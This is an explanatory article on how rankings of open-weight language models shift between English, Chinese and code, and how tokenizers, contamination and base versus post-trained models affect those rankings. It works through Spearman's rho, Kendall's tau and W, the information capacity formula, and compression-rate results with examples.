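# How language-model rankings change between English, Chinese and code

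## Scores, rankings and rank reversals

A ranking orders language models by their scores on a test, and the order depends heavily on the test material. *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) ranked eleven families of downloadable models by how well they predict text relative to the computation they use. Meta's Llama-3 came third on English PDF documents, last on Chinese web pages, and second on computer code. On a mixed corpus of books, web pages, code and papers it came ninth, so a programmer who looked only at the mixed ranking would have passed over the second-best family for code.

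Llama-3 may have learned little Chinese. But a ranking can also change by chance, or because models split text into tokens differently, a set of questions suits some models better, or voters in one country have different tastes.

### Models, tokens and tests

A model reads and predicts text in units called tokens. Its tokenizer cuts text into these units. On the mixed corpus that Yuan and colleagues used, a token averaged a little over four bytes, or about four English letters. A common Chinese character takes three bytes in the standard encoding. Tokenizers differ, so the same sentence may be twelve tokens for one model and fifteen for another. A model family, such as Qwen3, is a set of models of different sizes from one developer and generation. They usually share a tokenizer and most of their training data.

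Training has two stages. The first teaches the model only to predict text and yields a base model. The second, post-training, teaches it to follow instructions and reason at length. Yuan and colleagues found that post-training makes models worse at predicting plain text, and that the newer, more elaborate methods have a larger effect. They therefore tested base models, and could not fairly score OpenAI's gpt-oss or Microsoft's Phi-4, whose base models are not public. Tests of answering questions or writing working programs mostly use post-trained models, so the same family name in two rankings may refer to different models.

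An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also requires the training data and code. The best-known open-weight families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Zhipu's GLM, Moonshot AI's Kimi and DeepSeek's models. Closed models such as Claude and GPT are available only as an online service. Open weights matter for comparisons across languages because any researcher can run a new test on exactly the same model and often examine the base model too.

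A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a leaderboard is a public table that orders models by their scores on one benchmark or their average across many. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a typical leaderboard, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index of 1 September 2026, which has four closed models at the top followed by four open ones. Researchers use such averages to estimate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December. Each of these figures places a model on a single scale, so readers can't tell from them whether the model ranked fifth overall ranks first in Chinese.

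The tests in DeepSeek's own report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) include MMLU-Pro (exam-style questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the programming tests HumanEval and BigCodeBench. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds Chinese-SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions in Chinese, on which the V4 models scored between 71.5 and 84.4, depending on size and reasoning mode. Developers presumably publish all these scores as much for commercial as for scientific reasons. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have customers who write in Chinese, customers who write in English, and programmers, and a good score for one group is weak evidence that a model will suit another.

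### Disparity and rank reversal

A disparity is a difference in one model's performance between two languages or two domains. A domain is the kind of material in the test, such as news or Python code. A model that answers 90% of a set of questions correctly in English and 80% of the same questions in Chinese has a disparity of 10 points. A rank reversal occurs when model A beats model B in one language or domain and loses to it in another.

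Five invented models show how the two come apart. The table gives their English scores and two possible sets of Chinese scores.

| Model | English | Chinese, equal losses | Chinese, unequal losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 85 | 75 | 78 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 74 |
| D | 75 | 65 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 60 | 68 |

If every model loses 10 points in Chinese, each has a disparity but the ranking stays the same. If the losses are unequal but still average 10 points, A drops 20 points and B only 7, so A falls behind B. A also falls behind C, and D falls behind E.

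A falls behind B in Chinese when A's loss minus B's loss is larger than A's lead in English. Here the losses differ by 13 points and the lead was 5, so the ranking reverses. If A had lost 11 points and B 7, A would have lost more but still led by 79 to 78. A small lead in English is therefore easily reversed in Chinese, while a lead of 20 points rarely disappears.

Statisticians call unequal losses an interaction between model and language, and they measure it by subtracting the separate averages:

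interaction = score − model's average − language's average + overall average

For A in Chinese, with unequal losses, this is 70 − 80 − 70 + 75 = −5. A does 5 points worse in Chinese than its general strength and the general difficulty of Chinese would predict. With equal losses, the result is zero for every model. The same subtraction works for other pairs of factors. *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand long audio recordings, applies it to languages and domains. Averaged over eight models, Vietnamese scores were 14.2 points above the expected level for entertainment recordings and 13.3 points below it for product recordings.

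Both patterns in the invented table also appear in real results. *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) gave open-weight models the same 50 instances of each puzzle in every language, with eight attempts at each. English scores were consistently the highest, but more capable models did better in every language, so the broad order held. *WorldBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that handle calendars, documents and messages, had results closer to the column of unequal losses. Chinese was among the hardest settings for most models, but the Qwen models lost less there, and Qwen-3-32B had the highest Chinese score. These differences may not reflect language skill, since the paper also lists local document conventions and differences in task difficulty as possible causes.

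Unlike score disparities, rank reversals can be measured without a common scale. Yuan and colleagues adjust their scores by one constant for English PDFs and another for Chinese web pages, so the difference between Llama-3's English and Chinese scores is meaningless. Its fall from third in English to eleventh in Chinese is still meaningful, because each rank comes from comparing models on the same text. The same applies to exams. If C-Eval simply has harder questions than MMLU-Pro, every model will seem worse in Chinese, but the order won't change if the harder questions lower every model's score by the same amount.

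### Measuring how far two rankings differ

With many models, evaluators sum up all the changes of position in one number, a rank correlation. It runs from −1, when one order is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when the two are identical. Two versions are common. Spearman's rho uses the distance that each model moves:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, d is the difference between a model's two ranks, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. For the invented models with unequal losses:

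| Model | Rank in English | Rank in Chinese | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Kendall's tau ignores distance and counts pairs of models:

τ = (pairs in the same order − swapped pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Five models make ten pairs, three of which swap order between English and Chinese (A with B, A with C, and D with E). The other seven keep their order, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. This looks low given that most pairs keep their order, but τ can be converted to the share of pairs in the wrong order, which is (1 − τ)/2, here 0.3 (*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, 2026). *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports the share of pairs in the right order, which it calls decision accuracy, because readers can interpret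 it directly.

Rho can change when tau does not. Suppose A falls from first to fourth in Chinese, B, C and D each move up one place, and E stays last. Three pairs swap, as before, and tau is again 0.4. But A has moved three places, so the squared rank changes add up to 12 and rho drops from 0.6 to 0.4. Rho is therefore more sensitive to one model's long fall, such as Llama-3's.

Both formulas assume that no two models tie. When there are ties, evaluators compute rho as an ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks and replace tau with tau-b, a variant that adjusts for tied pairs. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, uses both. All versions leave out the scores behind the ranks, so a swap between models 0.1 points apart counts as much as one between models 20 points apart, even though the first may well be due to chance.

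### Hard languages and good models

Evidence that the same languages are hard for every model is not evidence that the same models are good in every language, or vice versa, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, tested whether the same languages are hard for every model. They ran seven open-weight models on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. For each benchmark, they ranked the languages from easiest to hardest for each model and measured the agreement among the seven rankings using Kendall's W. This statistic adds up each language's ranks and divides the spread of those totals by the spread that identical rankings would produce, so it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the rankings are identical. W was between 0.56 and 0.91 on 14 of the benchmarks and 0.31 on the other, XCOPA, which tests commonsense reasoning in 11 languages.

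With seven rankings, the average rho over all pairs is (7W − 1)/6, so unrelated rankings would give a W of about one seventh. A W of 0.91 corresponds to an average rho of 0.89, a W of 0.56 to 0.49, and XCOPA's W of 0.31 to only 0.19. The order of difficulty of the languages was nearly the same for all seven models on some benchmarks and only moderately similar on others. Languages with more digital material were generally easier, and the average score rose from 0.42 for those with the least to 0.70 for those with the most.

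None of this settles whether the same models are good in every language, as three more invented models make plain:

| Model | English | Chinese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Q | 80 | 70 | 40 |
| R | 70 | 65 | 50 |

English is easiest and Swahili hardest for all three models, so W is exactly 1. Yet the ranking of models in Swahili is the reverse of the English one, and P goes from best to worst. Conversely, the ranking of models can stay the same while the easiest language differs between them. If P scored 90 in English and 80 in Chinese while Q scored 60 and 70, P would be better in both languages, although English is easier for P and Chinese for Q.

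A value of W therefore means little unless the reader knows what was ranked and what produced the rankings. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) uses W to compare rankings of questions, not of languages or models. It estimates each question's difficulty in each language from the answers of about a hundred models, then checks whether the order of difficulty stays similar after translation. W was 0.54 for grade-school mathematics problems in 11 languages. For exam questions in seven languages it ranged from 0.51 to 0.66 depending on the subject, and was generally higher for science than for other fields.

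The tables in *DEPART* do contain some evidence on whether the same models are good in every language. Uppadhyay and colleagues sort languages into five tiers by available resources and give each model's average score in each tier. These are the lowest and the highest:

| Model | Fewest resources | Most resources |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B | 0.514 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.513 | 0.806 |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 0.473 | 0.808 |
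| gpt-oss-20b | 0.459 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.361 | 0.735 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 0.288 | 0.658 |
| Sarvam-30B | 0.244 | 0.448 |

Every model scores higher in the languages with more resources, but the top three reverse their order between the two columns. Four of the 21 pairs swap, which gives a tau of 0.62 and a rho of 0.82. Some of the margins are tiny, and Qwen3.5-122B is within 0.2 points of first place in both columns. The swap between Sarvam-105B, from an Indian developer, and Aya-Expanse-32B, from the Canadian company Cohere, is larger. Sarvam leads by 4 points in the lower-resource languages and Aya by 6 in the higher-resource ones. Part of the change may come from the benchmarks, which cover different sets of languages and use different questions.

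Uppadhyay and colleagues also estimated how much each factor contributes to the variation in scores. On benchmarks of knowledge and understanding, models typically differ from the average by about 15 points, and the interaction between model and language adds about 4. On reasoning benchmarks, the figures are about 6 and 5, so a language-specific gain or loss can reverse a typical overall lead much more easily in reasoning than in knowledge. The interaction is what remains after they account for measurable features such as a language's script and how finely a model's tokenizer splits its words. They attribute it to undisclosed training-data choices, which is plausible, but their observational data cannot confirm it. In reasoning, the interaction between model and benchmark was larger, at about 12 points, so a model's rank depended more on whether the test was mathematics or commonsense than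 on the language of the questions.

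## Predicting English, Chinese and code: the information capacity study

Yuan and colleagues ranked Llama-3 third on English PDFs, eleventh on Chinese web pages and second on code without asking it any questions. They fed each model a text and recorded the probability it gave to each token that came next. They used these probabilities to calculate how much the model could compress the text, then divided the saving by a measure of computation. A model family can therefore rise or fall in the rankings because of how well it predicts a kind of text or because its tokenizer cuts that text into larger or smaller pieces.

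### Why prediction is compression

Suppose that two people hold identical copies of a language model, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. Both run the model on the text so far, so both see the same probabilities for the next token. They can agree on short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. In the best possible code, a token with probability p costs

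cost in bits = −log₂ p

A token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit to encode, and one with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits. If a model gives "France" a probability of 1/2 after "Paris is the capital of", the word takes 1 bit, compared with 56 bits for the space and six letters uncompressed.

A token's ideal code length is usually not a whole number of bits, so the sender can't simply give each token its own code of that length. Arithmetic coding instead encodes the whole text as one number between 0 and 1. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the actual first token. The sender then divides that part in the same way for the second token, and so on. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval has a width of 1/64, and about 6 bits are enough to specify a number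 inside it. The receiver, who runs the same model, finds which part of the interval contains the number, reads off the first token and repeats the process.

Multiplying the probabilities is equivalent to adding the tokens' code lengths, so the length of the message is the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, plus a tiny overhead. The loss that developers train base models to reduce is this sum divided by the number of tokens, so a model that predicts the text better also gives a shorter message.

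*Nacrith* (2026) describes a working compressor of this kind, built on a model with only 135 million parameters, that shrank a British government report to 9.0% of its original size. The government published the report a year after the model's release, so the model could not have memorized it. An earlier compressor, FineZip, used the same model on the same report and needed 35% more bytes, partly because it handled the probabilities less precisely. Evaluators comparing models avoid such differences between compressors by calculating the ideal length from the probabilities, without writing a compressed file.

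### Loss per token and compression rate

Loss is an average per token, which makes it a poor basis for comparing models with different tokenizers. For example, two models might each encode a 60-byte (480-bit) sentence in 36 bits. If the first model's tokenizer splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the second's splits it into 15, their losses are 3.0 and 2.4 bits per token. The second model seems better, although both predict the sentence equally well. Dividing the 36 bits by the size of the text instead gives both models the same result, 0.6 bits per byte, or a compression rate of 7.5% (36/480).

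compression rate = 100 × loss per token / text bits per token

Text bits per token is the size of the uncompressed text in bits divided by the number of tokens. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, use the compression rate to compare base models on newly published text, and note that each score still describes a model and its tokenizer together. Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, make the same point by splitting bits per character into loss times tokens per character. Loss is enough to compare models within a family, because they share a tokenizer, but comparing models across families also requires tokens per character.

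The problem is large in Chinese. On the Chinese web pages in the study by Yuan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B has a loss of 3.651 bits per token, while TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained mostly on English, has a loss of 2.885. TinyLlama's loss is lower because each of its tokens contains less Chinese text, so ranking by loss alone would wrongly make it the better Chinese model.

### The information capacity formula

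Information capacity starts from the bits that a model saves on an average token, which is the size of the token's text minus the loss. The full formula is

information capacity = (text bits per token − loss per token + b) / log₂(computation per token)

Computation is the number of floating-point operations (additions and multiplications) that the model performs for each token. Yuan and colleagues calculate it from the number of layers and their widths. They take its base-2 logarithm because the cost of reaching a given performance has fallen exponentially over time. An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 15 billion operations, which gives a logarithm just under 34, and doubling the computation adds only 1 to the denominator.

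The count includes only the parameters that are active for a given token. This favors mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion parameters but activates 2.7 billion. Its loss on mixed text is 2.895 bits, close to the 2.944 bits of the ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, and it uses less than a fifth of the computation. It scores 0.2146, compared with 0.1978 for the ordinary model.

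The constant b is negative and is meant to give models of different sizes in one family nearly the same score. From the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one, for example, the saving on mixed text rises from 30.2 to 31.0 bits per token, less than 3%, while the logarithm of computation rises from 30.0 to 34.7, or 16%. Without b, the larger model would look much less efficient. With b = −24, the savings become 6.2 and 7.0 bits, and the scores are 0.2070 and 0.2030.

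The score barely changes with model size, so one small model is enough to estimate the loss of a larger model in the same family. Putting Qwen3-0.6B's score of 0.2070 and Qwen3-8B's computation into the formula gives a predicted loss of 2.79 bits on mixed text, 2.6% below the measured 2.868. Yuan and colleagues report errors within 3% for the whole Qwen3 family on English PDFs. For Qwen2.5 on English web pages, the errors run from about −6% to 8%, while an older scaling formula based on a single reference model can miss by more than 25%. This regularity is the main reason to rank families instead of single models, though an error of 0.07 bits is still larger than the gap between some rival models of the same size.

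The study uses five datasets and cuts every sample to its first 1,024 tokens.

| Dataset | Material | Samples | Constant b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed text | Books, web pages, code and papers in several languages | 200,000 | −24 |
| FinePDFs-en | English PDF files | 161,102 | −27 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational English web pages | 155,670 | −27 |
| Ch-FineWeb-Edu | Educational Chinese web pages | 116,090 | −18.7 |
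| NextCoder | Code in eight programming languages | 79,965 | −27 |

### How the order changes with the text

Yuan and colleagues average the scores within each family and rank the eleven families on each dataset. Llama-3 and Google's Gemma did badly on the Chinese web pages, where families from Chinese companies did better. The order changed again on code, where Gemma 3 scored 0.0386, while Qwen3, Tencent's Hunyuan and Mistral's Ministral-3 all scored above 0.15. It changed little between English web pages and English PDFs.

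The following values of Spearman's rho are calculated from the published ranks, not taken from the paper.

| Pair of datasets | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|
| English PDFs and English web pages | 0.93 |
| English PDFs and code | 0.44 |
| English PDFs and Chinese web pages | 0.32 |
| Chinese web pages and code | −0.15 |

For eleven families, rho equals 1 − Σd²/220, where Σd² is the sum of the squared rank changes. The rho of 0.93 between the two English sets means a sum of 16, so no family can have moved more than three places. Between English PDFs and Chinese the sum is 150. Llama-3's fall of eight places accounts for 64 of that, so much of the drop in correlation comes from one family. Between English PDFs and code the sum is 124, but Llama-3 moved only one place, so the other ten families account for almost all of it.

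Eleven families is a small sample for a correlation. If two rankings of eleven families were unrelated, rho would average zero with a standard deviation of 1/√10, or 0.32. Only the 0.93 is clearly higher than unrelated rankings could produce. The other three values are within 1.5 standard deviations of zero, and the difference between 0.32 and 0.44 is not meaningful. Each dataset has tens of thousands of samples, so the ranks of these families are probably stable, but another eleven families might not show the same pattern.

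Yuan and colleagues take the changes as evidence of strong linguistic biases in current models. This assumes that a family's score on Chinese text measures how well it handles Chinese, but much of the score depends on other factors.

### The tokenizer's share of the score

On four of the datasets, including the Chinese and the code, Yuan and colleagues find a correlation above 0.98 between information capacity and text bits per token. They call the tokenizer the dominant factor. Some correlation is inevitable because text bits per token are a term in the formula, and it is this strong because that term varies much more than the loss does. On mixed text, recent models range from 32.35 bits per token (Gemma 3) to 34.94 (DeepSeek-V3.1), a spread of 2.59. The losses of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters range from 2.822 to 3.155, a spread of 0.333, which is about an eighth as large.

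Three models of similar size show the consequence on mixed text. The last column is calculated from the published loss and token size.

| Model | Text bits per token | Loss | Bits saved | After subtracting 24 | Information capacity | Compression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 34.82 | 3.027 | 31.79 | 7.79 | 0.2288 | 8.69% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.80 | 2.868 | 30.93 | 6.93 | 0.2048 | 8.49% |
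| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.84 | 2.822 | 30.02 | 6.02 | 0.1779 | 8.59% |

GLM-4-9B ranks first of the three models by information capacity but last by compression rate. Llama-3.1-8B ranks last by information capacity and second by compression rate. The models differ much less in compression rate than in information capacity. GLM's information capacity is 29% higher than Llama's, yet GLM would compress a megabyte to 87 kilobytes, Llama to 86 and the third model to 85.

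Most of the apparent gap between GLM and Llama comes from subtracting a constant, 24, from the bits each model saves per token. GLM's tokens carry 6% more text than Llama's, and before the subtraction GLM saves 5.9% more bits per token. The subtraction leaves the difference at 1.8 bits but makes both savings much smaller, so GLM's advantage grows to 29%. It does not cause the change of order, since GLM already leads on bits saved. GLM leads because savings are counted per token, and a larger token has more bits to save.

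For example, two models could both compress text to 8.5% of its size, one using 33-bit tokens and the other 35-bit tokens. They would save 30.2 and 32.0 bits per token, which become 6.2 and 8.0 after the subtraction. At the same level of computation, the model with larger tokens would score about 30% higher, even though both predict equally well.

Better prediction can hardly make up for this, so a model family with small tokens can improve for years without overtaking one with large tokens. If Llama-3.1-8B kept its tokenizer and computation, it would need a loss of about 1.1 bits instead of 2.8 to match GLM-4-9B's score. Qwen2.5-72B, with nine times as many parameters as Llama-3.1-8B, still has a loss of 2.5.

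The compression rates are hard to compare because each model reads 1,024 of its own tokens. GLM therefore sees about 6% more of each document than Llama, and models usually predict later passages better because they have more context. Yuan and colleagues also ran the test with 2,048 tokens, and the rates were 8.42% for GLM, 8.33% for Qwen3 and 8.38% for Llama. The order is the same, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 0.21 to 0.08 points, which is too small to call any of the three a better predictor. Tan and colleagues cut their samples so that all models read the same text. They found Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B practically level overall, at 6.79% and 6.80%, with Qwen3 ahead on code.

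Under the formula, if information capacity were exactly constant within a family, it would equal the number of bits by which the loss falls each time computation doubles. In the published results, the loss falls by about 0.21 bits per doubling for Llama-3, 0.18 for Qwen3 and 0.14 for GLM-4, the reverse of their order by information capacity. The families cover different ranges of size, and gains tend to shrink as models grow, which may explain GLM-4's low figure. But even between models of roughly 2 and 8 billion parameters, Qwen3's loss falls less per doubling than Llama-3's.

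### The same check on Chinese and code

The published numbers allow part of the same calculation for the Chinese web pages. Yuan and colleagues report Qwen2's loss, score and computation, which give a token size of 31.2 bits, or about 1.3 Chinese characters, when put into the formula. Qwen3's tokens are the same size as Qwen2's on mixed text, and presumably in Chinese. If so, Qwen3-8B's Chinese score of 0.2784 implies a loss of about 3.0 bits and a compression rate of 9.8%.

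Llama-3.1-8B's Chinese score of 0.0533 determines only the difference between its average token size and its loss, which is 20.5 bits. If its tokens average 23 bits, its loss is 2.5 bits and its compression rate is 10.9%, not far behind Qwen3's. If they average 24 bits, its loss is 3.5 bits and its compression rate is 14.6%, far behind Qwen3's. Llama's last place in Chinese is therefore compatible with either nearly competent or very poor prediction.

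TinyLlama is an extreme case. Its information capacity is 0.068, against 0.279 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Yet its published scores and losses imply Chinese tokens of about 23.7 bits and a compression rate of 12.2%, close to Qwen2.5-1.5B's 11.7%. That is surprising for a model trained mostly on English, and the token size may be wrong. TinyLlama uses the Llama 2 tokenizer, which splits many Chinese characters into separate bytes, and software can easily miscount the size of these fragments. If the true token size is smaller, TinyLlama compresses Chinese worse than the calculation suggests.

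Gemma 3's low score on code has a similar explanation. It scores 0.0386, while Qwen3, Hunyuan and Ministral-3 all score above 0.15. The gap between 0.0386 and 0.15 corresponds to about 3.8 bits per token, more than the entire loss of a typical 8-billion-parameter model on mixed text. Worse prediction could hardly produce such a gap, so Gemma's tokenizer must split code into much smaller pieces than the others do. The score doesn't show whether Gemma also predicts code less well.

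The tokenizer is partly linked to language skill. A developer who wants a good Chinese model will usually use plenty of Chinese text both to build the tokenizer and to train the model. Large Chinese tokens therefore suggest investment in Chinese, and a ranking dominated by tokenizers may still put model families in roughly the right order. But it is a poor guide to the size of the gaps between them, and it can misplace the models of a developer who reuses an old tokenizer with new data.

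### Test text that models wrote or selected

Two of the datasets have a connection with Llama. One is NextCoder, whose code was all generated by GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. Models trained on similar data with similar methods tend to write alike, so Llama models may predict part of this code more easily than other model families do. Xuyang and colleagues exclude code that a model wrote or processed from their own test set, because they expect it to favor particular model families. Llama-3's second place on code may therefore partly reflect this similarity. Scoring the GPT-4o and Llama samples separately would show whether Llama-3's advantage disappears on the GPT-4o code.

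The other connection is weaker. FineWeb-Edu's English pages were chosen with the help of quality ratings by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but people wrote the pages, and Llama only influenced which ones were kept. The English PDFs involved no such ratings and still gave almost the same ranking, so the filter probably had little effect on the order. The Chinese text in Ch-FineWeb-Edu was selected by a similar method.

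Contamination may matter more than the filter. FineWeb-Edu and Ch-FineWeb-Edu are public training datasets for language models, so any developer could have used them. A model family trained on these pages would predict them better than it predicts new pages of the same kind. Evaluators can avoid this by using text published after the models were released, as Tan and colleagues do.

### The case for counting tokens

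Yuan and colleagues designed information capacity to measure efficiency, so the tokenizer belongs in the score, even though this makes GLM-4's high score misleading as a sign of better prediction. Providers usually charge by the token and models write one token at a time, so an answer with fewer tokens costs less and arrives sooner at the same price and speed per token. A model with a fixed token limit can also read more text if each token holds more. A compression rate doesn't reflect these advantages, because it would be the same for two equally good predictors even if one needed twice as many tokens.

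How much the tokenizer saves can be worked out for one megabyte of the mixed text:

| Model | Tokens | Computation (trillions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 229,800 | 4,111 |
| Qwen3-8B | 236,700 | 3,654 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 243,600 | 3,722 |

GLM-4-9B needs 6% fewer tokens than Llama-3.1-8B, which saves money if both cost the same per token. But GLM is slightly larger and does more computation per token, so it needs 10% more computation than Llama for the whole megabyte. Qwen3-8B uses the least computation of the three and compresses the text best, yet GLM scores 12% higher. This is because the logarithm in the score's denominator reduces the effect of computation per token. GLM's extra computation per token adds less than 1% to the denominator, while its extra text per token counts in full in the numerator.

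A buyer estimating the cost of processing Chinese documents would learn more from the tokens per megabyte and the price per token, both easy to look up or measure, than from the scores. For that purpose, the tokenizer's advantage in this example is about 6%, not the 29% difference in scores.

### Why the study uses base models

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which also tested base models, explains that post-training makes a model worse at predicting arbitrary text because the model learns to predict text in the form of a request and a response.

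ByteDance released the base model of Seed-OSS-36B in two versions, with and without artificial instruction data in the training text, which makes for an unusually clear measurement. Yuan and colleagues measured an information capacity of 0.17633 without the data and 0.17628 with it, practically the same. The post-trained version scored 0.15995. All three share a tokenizer and use the same computation, so the whole drop must come from the loss, which rises by about 0.59 bits per token and takes the compression rate from 7.9% to 9.7%. After post-training, the 36-billion-parameter model predicts plain text slightly worse than the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, which has about a twentieth of its parameters.

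The newer methods that do the most damage use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of training the model to imitate text. A ranking of post-trained models by information capacity would therefore reflect differences in post-training as well as in language and domain, and the newest models might well rank lowest.

Base models avoid that problem, but few people use them directly. The rankings by Yuan and colleagues show how well model families predicted Chinese or code before post-training, which can still add a good deal of practical skill.

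### From compression to benchmark scores

There was already strong evidence that compression is related to ability before information capacity was introduced. Huang and colleagues compared 31 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. For each area they collected about 100 million characters of recent text: web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding, and mathematics papers for mathematics. They calculated bits per character for every model. The average benchmark score had a Pearson correlation of −0.93 with bits per character, so models that needed fewer bits tended to score higher. A straight line predicted the scores with a typical error of 3.1 points.

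Huang and colleagues found a much weaker relationship between compression and scores when the text didn't match the task, as when they compared mathematics scores with compression of ordinary web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. A model's compression of English therefore predicts its Chinese or coding ability less well than its compression of Chinese or code would. The researchers left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because those models scored higher than their compression predicted, and a test for memorized text suggested that their training data had included benchmark questions.

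Later work on code found a curve instead of a straight line. Xuyang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer code models on the same Python benchmarks and found no clear linear relationship. They then widened the tests to several programming languages and to tasks such as repairing and explaining code, and gave each model brief extra training on about 5,000 examples so that it would answer in a usable format. With these changes, bits per character had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the benchmark score. Under that curve, each equal reduction in bits per character multiplies the score by the same factor, so models that are already good gain more points. The earlier straight line would then be a short stretch of the curve.

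Both studies used bits per character, in which differences between tokenizers largely cancel out. They support compression as a sign of ability, but they do not show that bits saved per token would work as well. For that, Yuan and colleagues offer evidence of their own. Among models with 7 to 12 billion active parameters, scores on MMLU, an English exam benchmark, correlated best with information capacity on English text. In Chinese, they compared three models on C-Eval:

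| Model | Information capacity on Chinese text | C-Eval score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0533 | 52.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.1838 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2784 | 83.4 |

Information capacity and the exam put the three models in the same order, but two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six. The gaps between the models match less well. Gemma is more than halfway from Llama to Qwen3 in information capacity but less than a third of the way on the exam.

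For code, Yuan and colleagues cite scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Gemma-3-12B scored 25.7, while Hunyuan-7B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-3-8B scored between 57.0 and 61.6. This matches Gemma's low information capacity on code, but the scores are the highest the developers reported, and they come from post-trained models. Qwen3 can reason at length before it answers, which helps greatly with such problems, and Gemma 3 has no comparable mode. Much of Gemma's deficit may therefore come from post-training, which a base model's information capacity cannot reflect.

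## Fiction, news, science and source code: rankings by text genre

Rankings by compression rate avoid most of the tokenizer's effect, but they still change with the kind of text. For Uncheatable Eval, Tan and colleagues calculated the compression rates of 80 base models, of 0.1 to 36 billion parameters, on text from July 2026. Larger models predicted every kind of text better, but models of similar size often swapped ranks between genres.

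The test has 14 categories with 500 samples each. Four cover general text (English fiction, news, English encyclopedia articles and non-English encyclopedia articles), five cover scientific papers (biology, computer science, mathematics, physics and other sciences), and five cover files from code repositories (C++, JavaScript, Python, Markdown documentation and other code). Tan and colleagues cut each sample to fit within 3,584 tokens under each of eight tokenizers, so that every model could process the same text.

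A model's overall score is the plain average of its 14 compression rates. Science and code supply ten of the 14, so they count for far more than fiction and news, which supply one each.

### New text and contamination

New text lowers the risk of contamination because a model cannot be trained on articles written after its training ended. The notes to the first version of the test, *Jellyfish042/uncheatable_eval* (2024), call it "impossible" for text one or two weeks old to be in the training data of released models.

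Tan and colleagues are more cautious. Publication dates can be unreliable, and developers do not always state when their training data end. *LLMLagBench* estimates the training cutoff independently by testing what a model knows about recent events. Text that looks new may also be old, for example when a programmer posts a project in July that includes files from an earlier one. *The Contamination Paradox* reports that scores rise with the number of copies in the training data, so a single earlier copy may do little harm.

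The protection also fades as the test text ages and new models train on it. Jellyfish042's repository *UncheatableEval* has text for every month from May to October 2024, then only for January, April and July 2025. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)* listed 95 models in late November 2026, some of them dated 31 October. It didn't give the month of its text, so readers can't tell whether the text is newer than those models.

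Language models probably wrote some of the new code and articles from July 2026, so these samples may favor similar models, as NextCoder may favor Llama. The filters that Tan and colleagues describe remove short, garbled and near-duplicate samples, but not machine-written ones.

In earlier work, Paloma (2024) compared how well models predict text from many domains, and FreshBench (2025) compared how well they predict text from different dates. *Longitudinal Evaluation of LLMs via Data Compression* used text from every month between 2017 and 2024. A model that compresses old text much better than new text has probably memorized some of the old text.

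### Reversals between models of similar size

The table shows compression rates in percent for two pairs of similar-sized models and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss model designed for many languages. Lower rates are better.

| Text | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English fiction | 9.17 | 9.73 | 9.89 | 10.21 | 10.48 |
| News | 7.46 | 8.25 | 8.01 | 8.61 | 8.46 |
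| Non-English encyclopedia | 6.09 | 7.49 | 7.45 | 8.12 | 7.05 |
| Mathematics papers | 5.98 | 5.78 | 6.36 | 6.15 | 7.55 |
| Python | 4.15 | 4.24 | 5.08 | 4.74 | 5.42 |
| All 14 categories | 6.00 | 6.24 | 6.79 | 6.80 | 7.25 |

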